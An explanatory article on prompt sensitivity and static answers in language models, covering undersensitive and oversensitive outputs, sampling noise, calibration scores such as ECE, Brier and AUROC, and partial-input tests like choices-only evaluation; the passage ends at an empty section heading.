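# Prompt sensitivity and static answers: testing whether a language model's output depends on the question

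## What it means for an answer to depend on the question

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. The prompt may hold a question, instructions, a document to consult or a list of options to choose from. People who ask a model a question expect the reply to depend on what the question means. But the reply may stay the same when the question has changed enough to need a different answer, or it may change when only the wording or layout has changed.

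Suppose someone wants to get their car washed at a car wash 100 metres from home, and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to be there. If they say instead that they need the car "cleaned" and that the place is 100 metres "from here", the question means the same thing and has the same answer. If they want a coffee from a shop 100 metres away, very little of the text has changed, but walking is now the sensible choice.

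Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on six wordings of the car-wash question and a set of coffee-shop questions in *The Model Says Walk*. Six models favoured walking in every wording of the car-wash question, just as they did for a coffee shop the same distance away. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash and walking to the coffee shop. Commercial chat assistants have made the same mistake as the six. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek to a 50-metre version of the question. Both recommend walking, with numbered reasons, and one adds that the only reason to drive would be trouble with walking.

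A *content change* is an edit to the prompt that alters its meaning, so that the correct answer, or the proper level of confidence, should change. Replacing the car wash with a coffee shop is a content change. A *form change* is an edit to wording, layout, option order or labels that leaves the meaning, and so the correct answer, the same, such as rewording the car-wash question. A model is *undersensitive* when its output stays the same after a content change, and *oversensitive* when its output changes after a form change. A *static answer* is an output that stays the same, or nearly the same, after a content change.

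### Variation that comes from chance

A model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In a step called sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

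Two runs of the same prompt can therefore give different answers. Li and colleagues also collected ten replies per model to each of 142 everyday questions whose answers, like that of the car-wash question, depend on an unstated requirement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered correctly in 84.0% of individual replies, but got all ten right on only 71.8% of the questions. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the figures were 78.3% and 47.9%. The two figures for each model would be equal if its replies never varied between runs.

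Even at temperature 0, a commercial service can still give different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. A different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token scores highest.

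Random sampling can change a model's answer even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives its favoured one with probability *p*. Two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* = 0.9. A tester who rewords a set of such questions, runs each version once and finds that 18% of the answers changed may have measured only sampling noise. The same noise can make a static answer look responsive to a change in the question's content.

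Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt give a baseline for how much a model's output varies when the wording stays the same. *Brittlebench* (2026), a robustness benchmark, divides the variation in a model's results into stable differences in difficulty between items, the effect of the prompt's wording, and run-to-run variation. If a test does not separate the last two, its figure for the effect of wording is only an upper bound. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a language model used as a judge can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming less consistent across wordings, or the reverse.

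Changing the content of a text also changes its words, so a changed answer may be a response to either. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, 14.1% of the answers changed, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Changed answers after a content change are therefore weak evidence that the model responded to the content, unless the answers change more, or more consistently in the right direction, than they would after a rewording of similar size.

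### Four possible behaviours

With chance set aside, the two kinds of edit give four combinations.

| | Output stays the same after a form change | Output changes after a form change |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes after a content change** | Follows the question (wanted) | Oversensitive |
| **Output stays the same after a content change** | Undersensitive: a static answer | Oversensitive and undersensitive |

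Only the top left cell describes the desired behavior. Even there the answer may be wrong, because the table records only whether the output changes, not whether it changes to the correct answer. In practice, models rarely change their answers in exactly the wrong direction. Li and colleagues tested ten models, most of them from 2025 or 2026, on 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reversed the right choice. Across all ten models, they found only one case in which a model's usual choices were the wrong way round.

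Models can fall in the bottom right cell, even though it sounds contradictory. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models in the car-wash experiment, favoured walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question and also favoured walking to the coffee shop, so its answer was static on that question. On a question of the same type, about getting a flat tyre replaced at a shop 80 metres away, it favoured driving in four wordings and walking in the other two. This variation was not due to chance, because Li and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the two words directly instead of sampling answers.

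Both failures can occur because the answer depends too much on the wrong part of the prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced the stated distance with the vaguer "not far from my home", Qwen3-8B's preference shifted 7.6 times as much as when they replaced the whole errand with "take care of something". Changing the distance can therefore change the answer even if the right choice stays the same, while changing the errand may not change the answer. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it rose to 38 with different replacement text. Li and colleagues treat it only as a rough ranking.

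*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that match images to captions. The SigLIP models gave inconsistent scores to paraphrases of the same caption and did little better than chance at scoring the original caption above one with an altered meaning.

This field of research is usually called "prompt sensitivity", but the term covers only the effects of changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the effects of subtle changes that are irrelevant to the meaning, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses it for changes in performance when a prompt is paraphrased. By either definition, a program that printed "walk" in reply to everything would have no prompt sensitivity. A low sensitivity score is therefore a good sign only if there is separate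 evidence that the output responds to the prompt's content.

A change in the prompt can change a model's answer without causing an error. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave small open models the same pair of sentences under different instructions, some directing attention to contradiction and others to support. Such instructions change the task, so the user may want some of the resulting changes in the answers. Before calling a change oversensitivity, a tester has to establish that the two prompts specify the same task.

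### Static answers and stable ones

A model asked for the capital of France in twenty different wordings should answer "Paris" every time, but its answer should change when it is asked for the capital of Spain. Paraphrasing a question therefore cannot reveal a static answer, one that stays the same whatever is asked. The tester has to change the question so that a different answer becomes correct.

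A model that recalls a stock answer can solve a familiar riddle but fail when the riddle is changed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, since Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 such pairs, with extended reasoning switched off. The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). The more fully the models had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and to get its altered version wrong.

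A static answer can also be correct on the version that a tester happens to try. "Drive" is right for the car wash, so a model that always recommended driving would get full marks on a test made up of car-wash questions. Capable models do something similar. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in which an edit removes a hidden requirement, for example by changing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, into a lamp. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right essentially every time when the requirement applied, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually made the same choice after the edit had removed the reason for it. Accuracy can therefore fail to reveal a static answer, and so can calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right).

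The term describes outputs, and the probabilities behind them may still change with the question. Qwen3-8B's scores made "walk" roughly a million times as probable as "drive" for a coffee shop 10 metres away, but about 150 times as probable for a car wash at the same distance. The answer was "walk" both times, although the errand had a large effect on the model's computation. Whether that counts as dependence on the question is partly a matter of what one wants to know. A user who sees only the word "walk" doesn't benefit from the shift, but a researcher studying what information the model has available would be wrong to conclude that the errand had no effect.

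### The question, the supplied material and the answer being rated

A prompt often contains more than a question, and an output may depend on some parts of the prompt but not others. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes a question-answering system that was given a passage about a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline, after which the Spanish renamed the fort San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the system answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. Asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to after the attack, it again answered "San Mateo", with 99% probability, so its answer did not depend on which of the two names was in the question.

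Testing whether a model follows the supplied material requires changing the material instead of the question. For example, a tester could keep the question about Fort Caroline and edit the passage so that the Spanish choose another name. A model that still answers "San Mateo", perhaps because the name occurred in its training data, is not following the passage, even if it handles every change to the question correctly. In a multiple-choice test, the supplied material includes the options, and a model can sometimes pick the right one without being given the question.

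When a model rates its confidence in an answer, the rating should depend on the answer. "San Mateo" and "St. Augustine" cannot both be 90% likely to be the fort's new name. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) set out three requirements for confidence ratings: they should hold steady when the prompt is reworded, hold steady across answers that mean the same, and change when the meaning of the answer changes. They applied ten methods of estimating confidence to 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. Most of the methods did well on the first two requirements and poorly on the third. The first two are easy to meet, since a method that always returned 90% would satisfy both.

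### Origins in reading comprehension

Earlier research had shown that image classifiers could be oversensitive, since a change too small for a person to see could flip their output. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) argued that systems for answering questions about a passage had the reverse weakness, which they called overstability. The systems could not tell a sentence that answered the question from one that merely shared words with it. When Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of each passage, the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) across 16 systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" when they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl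 XXXIV".

That experiment is harder to classify than it looks. Welbl and colleagues later listed added distractors among the edits that preserve meaning, which makes the failure one of oversensitivity. Both readings have some merit, because the answer changed when it should have stayed the same, and it changed because the system treated two different statements as equivalent. The added sentence changes what the passage says but not the correct answer, so it is neither a content change nor a form change in the sense used here.

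Welbl and colleagues' attack fits the definitions better. They swapped names or other words in a question and searched for versions to which the system gave its original answer with higher probability than before. The system, built on the language model BERT, had been trained on data that included unanswerable questions and could reply that there was no answer. Name swaps still succeeded on more than half of the questions tested, and swaps of other words succeeded on up to 95% with a large enough search. The 95% figure overstates undersensitivity, because when Welbl and colleagues inspected a sample of successful attacks by hand, only 51% of the word swaps had produced a sound question that needed a different response, compared with 84% of the name swaps. Some of the remaining swaps made the question ungrammatical or nonsensical, and others, such as replacing "annual" with "every year", did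 not change the correct answer.

Other work from these years treated the two failures as a pair. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) described them as complementary in image classifiers and studied the trade-off between them. The benchmark suite *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included tests of both kinds for language models, called invariance and equivariance. It limited the invariance tests to classification, question answering and information retrieval, because for long free-form text it is hard to specify how the reference answer should change when the prompt does.

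## Why accuracy and calibration scores can miss a static answer

Most benchmarks score a model by its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. A program that gives the same answer to every question scores the share of questions for which that answer is right. If it always gives the test's most common answer, it scores the *majority-class rate*. On a test with four possible answers, this rate is 25% if the answers are equally common and higher if they are not, as is the case on many tests.

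*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs about 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. "Yes" is correct for 62.31% of the training questions, so a program that always printed "yes" would score about 62%. The paper's best model trained on BoolQ alone reached 69.6%, only 7 or 8 points better.

Real models sometimes give one answer to everything, or nearly everything. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a small Qwen model until each weight in its linear layers took one of only three values. On the four-option exam benchmark MMLU, the compressed model answered "A" to 13,852 of 14,042 questions and scored 22.97%. That is below the 25% expected by chance, which gives people a reason to look at the answers. But the model also gave a single label throughout three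 tests whose correct answers were less evenly split, and scored 62.7% on BoolQ, 69.7% on a paraphrase test and 65.7% on a grammar test. The uncompressed model had the same three scores, so the compressed one appeared to have kept 100% of its ability on these tests.

The usual remedy is *balanced accuracy*. The tester computes accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no", then averages the two. A constant answer gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so it scores 50% regardless of how many questions are in each group. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses this measure for a task in which a model judges whether each step in a chain of reasoning is correct. On 462 steps about tracking objects, Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.85% on ordinary accuracy but 69.07% on balanced accuracy. These scores imply that it recognised at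 most 53% of the faulty steps.

A tester can also measure how often a model gives its most frequent answer. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports this share for a model that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes. With one prompt, 99% of the replies named the same class and accuracy was 11.1%, which is chance for nine classes. With a different prompt, the most frequent answer made up 22% of the replies and accuracy was 40%, so the model could distinguish many of the images. The share is informative only when compared with the answer key, because an accurate model also repeats itself when most of the correct answers are the same.

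A model can pass these checks even if its answers don't depend on the question. A balanced accuracy reliably above 50% shows only that the answers depend on something in the prompt, which may be the passage or the answer options.

### Three scores for confidence

Some evaluations also collect the model's confidence in each answer. This may be *stated confidence*, a probability that the model writes out, or *token confidence*, which the tester computes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Like an answer, confidence can be static, and the most common score for it does not reveal this.

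Confidence is calibrated if, among the answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this with the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute ECE, we sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin $B_m$, we take the gap between the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The best possible value is 0.

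The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The score is *strictly proper*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the probability they believe.

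AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures *discrimination*, or how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

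$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the confidence in the correct answer and $p^{-}$ is the confidence in the wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some papers leave out the term for ties, but it matters here because constant confidence produces only ties. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that ECE treats confidence as a probability, while AUROC uses only the order of the values.

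### Two models with the same accuracy and the same ECE

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives a confidence of 70% every time. Model B gives 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and gives 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

Both have an ECE of 0. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Model B's answers fall into two bins, and the numbers match in each. The Brier scores differ:

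$$\mathrm{BS}_A=\frac{70(0.7-1)^2+30(0.7-0)^2}{100}=\frac{6.3+14.7}{100}=0.21$$

$$\mathrm{BS}_B=\frac{45(0.9-1)^2+5(0.9-0)^2+50(0.5)^2}{100}=\frac{0.45+4.05+12.5}{100}=0.17$$

AUROC compares each of the 70 correct answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. Ties count as half. Every pair is a tie for Model A, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Model B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850 pairs are ties. Its AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74.

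Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use a model like A to illustrate perfect calibration. They reviewed developers' reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They want a calibration score published beside the main score for every benchmark, but if that score were ECE, Models A and B would look identical. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not measure whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. That is a fair objection to using AUROC alone, but Model A's 70% does not help anyone decide which of its answers to check.

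A constant confidence does not have to match the accuracy very closely to get a low ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.05.

Computing ECE separately for different groups of questions can reveal that a model's confidence is constant. If Model A had got the same questions right and wrong as Model B, its ECE would be 0.2 on each half, the easier and the harder. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark without being calibrated on its parts. The paper's example is less persuasive because it uses only questions the model got wrong, where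 any confidence above zero counts as miscalibrated, even if it was reasonable. Grouping questions by topic or difficulty, without looking at the model's results, is a fairer test.

### Where the difference of 0.04 comes from

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, $\pi(p)$ is the share of correct answers among those with confidence $p$, and $\bar\pi$ is the overall accuracy:

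$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-\pi(p))^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(p)-\bar\pi)^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

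Models A and B both have a reliability term of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so their Brier scores differ only because of resolution. Model A's confidence never varies, so its resolution is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. Model B's accuracy is 0.2 above the average in one group and 0.2 below it in the other, which gives a resolution of 0.2² = 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.17.

Because uncertainty changes with accuracy, raw Brier scores can mislead when models differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% as its confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475. This is far better than Model B's score, yet the model's confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing each model's Brier score with its own $\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)$ helps, since a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would get that score.

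Confidence can be informative and still score worse than this constant. Siegert constructs a forecaster for events whose true probability is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster gives the exact probability in every case except the last, where it gives 100%. Its reliability term (0.034) exceeds its resolution (0.029), so it does slightly worse than a constant forecast of 30%. Yet it ranks all the events in the right order, with an AUROC of about 0.73. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy, but the Brier score alone doesn't show whether their confidence was static or merely too high.

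Resolution also has a limitation, because it ignores whether predictions point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of a classifier whose predictions are exactly reversed but which has the highest possible resolution. If Model B swapped its two confidence levels, its resolution would remain 0.04, but its reliability term would rise from 0 to 0.16, its Brier score would rise to 0.33, and its AUROC would fall to 0.26.

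Training can improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but discrimination (AUROC) did not rise. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

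Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the model behaved before this training, when fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the outputs it produces. They prove that, in a simplified version of the process, the adjustment for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model produces that value. Training therefore hardly ever reinforces low values, even where they would earn a better reward, and mostly moves probability among the few high values the model already uses. A strictly proper score makes honest confidence optimal, but training on it may not reach that optimum.

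### A simulation with several answers per question

Models A and B gave one answer per question. When a model can give several, confidence may vary between questions without varying between the answers to any one of them. Xia and colleagues built a simulation to find out how well such confidence can score. It contains no language model and no text, only random numbers. They created 100,000 questions and gave each a difficulty $d$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each question received ten answers, and each answer had a probability of $1-d$ of being correct. They then compared four ways of assigning confidence:

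- The *oracle* gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one.
- The *difficulty-only* estimator gives $1-d$ to all ten answers, right or wrong. (Xia and colleagues label it "constant", because it is constant within a question.)
- The *single constant* gives 0.5, the average accuracy, to every answer in the dataset.
- The *random* estimator gives each answer either 1 or 0, with a probability of $1-d$ for 1, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

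They computed the usual scores and also measured two of their own requirements for confidence, that it stay stable across answers with the same meaning and that it change when the meaning changes. The simulation treats all correct answers to a question as having one meaning and all wrong answers as having another.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
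| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty only | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Single constant | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

AUROC reveals the single constant, as it did with Model A, but not the difficulty-only estimator, which reaches 0.83 without using the answer. In Xia and colleagues' experiments on real models, a method that uses only the question had an average AUROC of 0.82 on one set of trivia questions.

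The exact value of the Brier score is 1/6. Write $q=1-d$ for the chance that an answer is correct, which is also the confidence it gets. The expected squared error for a question is then

$$q(1-q)^2+(1-q)q^2=q(1-q),$$

and averaging over a uniform $q$ gives

$$\int_0^1 q(1-q)\,dq=\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16\approx 0.17.$$

The decomposition gives the same number. Half of all answers are correct, so uncertainty is 1/4. The confidence is calibrated, so the reliability term is 0 and resolution is the variance of $q$, which is 1/12 for a uniform variable. The score is therefore 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) presents this subtraction as an instance of the law of total variance, in which the spread that remains once the forecast is known equals the total spread minus the part the forecast explains. Here that part is a third of the total.

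AUROC takes one more step. Correct answers come disproportionately from easy questions, so among them $q$ has density $2q$, while among wrong answers it has density $2(1-q)$. The probability that the first is larger than the second is

$$\int_0^1 2q\,(2q-q^2)\,dq=\tfrac43-\tfrac12=\tfrac56\approx 0.83.$$

The random estimator beats chance for the same reason. It gives a confidence of 1 more often on easy questions, where more of the answers are correct.

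These values depend on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If all were equally hard, the difficulty-only estimator would be constant and its AUROC would be 0.5. A wider spread improves its scores. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dataset in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and its confidence matches those rates. If half of the questions are easy, the Brier score is 0.0475 and the AUROC is 0.95, even though the model's confidence doesn't distinguish between right and wrong answers to the same question. A high AUROC on a benchmark of mixed difficulty is therefore weak evidence that a model can assess its own answers.

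### Three kinds of confidence and their uses

*Constant confidence* is the same for every question and answer. *Question-level confidence* changes with the question but is the same for every answer to a given question. *Answer-level confidence* also changes with the answer. Constant and question-level confidence are *answer-independent* because neither changes with the answer being rated.

How much this matters depends on how the confidence scores are used. One use is to keep the most confident answers and pass the remaining questions to a person. Another is to pick the best of several candidate answers to one question. The table shows results for both uses on the simulated questions, with ties broken at random.

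| Confidence | Correct answers after keeping the more confident half | Correct answers after picking the most confident of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% |
| Question-level (difficulty only) | 75% | 50% |
| Answer-level (oracle) | 100% | 91% |

Using question-level confidence to keep the more confident half leaves the questions with $d$ below 0.5, where answers are right 75% of the time on average. It can't help choose among ten answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same score. The oracle fails at that choice only when all ten answers are wrong, which happens on 1/11 of the questions. Real answer-level confidence would do less well than the oracle.

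Question-level confidence is thus useful for deciding which questions a person should handle. In the earlier example, Model B's confidence could be purely question-level, and passing on the 50 questions at 50% would leave 50 answers, of which 90% are right. With Model A, about 70% of the remaining answers would be right whichever 50 questions were passed on. But five of Model B's wrong answers would still be given with 90% confidence, and question-level confidence cannot identify mistakes on easy questions. This is presumably why Xia and colleagues list sensitivity to the answer as a requirement for cascades, in which a cheap model's doubtful cases are passed to a stronger one. A cascade can work without this sensitivity but will catch fewer errors.

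The confidence also has to track difficulty, which a model's forecast before it starts work may not do. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models gave before solving a problem with the confidence they gave afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before and 0.791 after. The forecast would have been useless for deciding which problems to pass on, even though that decision needs only question-level information. The improvement afterwards may not mean that the model was assessing its answer, because working on a problem also reveals how hard it is.

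Taubenfeld and colleagues propose a score called *within-question discrimination* for judging how well confidence helps choose between candidate answers. It measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. They tested it with nine open models from 2024 on four reasoning benchmarks. The models answered each question up to 30 times, and the final answer was the winner of a vote weighted by confidence. If confidence depended only on the question, all the weights would be equal and this would be an ordinary majority vote.

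The best-calibrated method was the least useful in this vote. Asking a model to rate each answer 0 or 1 gave an ECE of 0.005, after a standard rescaling, and within-question discrimination of 52.2%. Weighting ten answers by these ratings used 10% less computation than an equally accurate unweighted vote. Weighting them instead by the probability the model assigned to the rating "1" used 46% less. That method had a worse ECE, 0.030, but higher within-question discrimination, 62.3%.

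The training target can determine which kind of confidence a model learns. If the target is the share of attempts in which the model solved the question, every answer to that question has the same target, and the model learns question-level confidence. Wang and colleagues instead used the average of that share and the answer's correctness (1 or 0). For a question that the model solves 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The mean target is still 0.6, so these targets preserve calibration for the question as a whole while separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Training on them before reinforcement learning improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

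## Experiments that remove the question

If an answer depends on the question, deleting the question should make the answer worse. In a *partial-input test*, the tester removes part of the prompt, runs the model on the rest and compares its accuracy with the majority-class rate. A model's *choices-only accuracy* is its score on a multiple-choice test when it is given only the options.

### Early tests on sentence pairs and passages

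In 2018, several groups ran partial-input tests on natural language inference, a task in which a system is given a premise and a hypothesis and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, the classifiers scored higher than always giving the most common label would have. On SNLI, the largest dataset, the classifier scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label and 89.3% for the best system of the time, which used both the premise and the hypothesis.

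The way people wrote the hypotheses made the labels predictable. For SNLI, crowdworkers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The contradiction said she is not taking money for them, and the neutral hypothesis added that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so a classifier can learn to associate "not" with that label without seeing the premise.

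Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from the question one at a time. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the word whose removal is estimated to lower the model's confidence in its answer the least, and stops before the answer changes. One example uses a passage in which John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system and Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did".

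A version of the procedure that searches for the shortest possible input shortened questions about a passage to an average of 2.3 words. People who saw the shortened questions scored 31.7 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full questions.

Input reduction shows that a model's confidence can stay high after a question has become unanswerable. One passage named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos had practised. The method removed "Broncos" first, yet confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues point out that the systems had not been trained to be unsure about such input. After they trained the systems to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average length of a reduced question grew to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. Because input reduction keeps only the deletions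 that preserve an answer, it cannot show how often removing a typical word makes no difference.

### Large language models with only the options

Those classifiers had learned the patterns in each dataset from thousands of training examples. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) were the first to show that large language models can do something similar with only a few examples in the prompt. They tested four open models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on three benchmarks with four options per question: ARC (school science questions), MMLU, and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The prompt contained 5 to 25 examples that gave the options and the correct answer but not the question, followed by a new set of options.

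Choices-only accuracy was significantly above the majority-class rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, by LLaMA-2, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks with correct answers written by people and wrong ones written by a model, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

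Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the tests. The researchers kept the question but made the options useless by putting the correct answer in all four places, leaving the options blank or omitting them. A model that had memorised which letter was correct could still give it. Accuracy rose above the majority-class rate only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence against memorised letters, but a model that had memorised the text of the correct answer would fail this test and could still recognise that text among ordinary options.

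Next, Balepur and colleagues tested whether some options simply look correct on their own. The models saw one option at a time, without the question, and labelled it true or false. To allow comparison with choices-only accuracy, a model scored 1/*n* if it labelled *n* options true and the correct one was among them, 0 if the correct one was not among them, and 1/4 if it labelled none true. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than choices-only accuracy, so the models were probably also comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, so comparison cannot explain their results there.

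The third explanation was *question inference*, which means working out the question from the options. The models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, they were about as accurate as when they saw only the options. Using a random question from the test gave lower accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, but that comparison is weak because an unrelated question can mislead a model. Better evidence comes from 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 got right by inventing a question. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and about 18 of those 43 questions meant the same as the original.

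### Models that reason before answering

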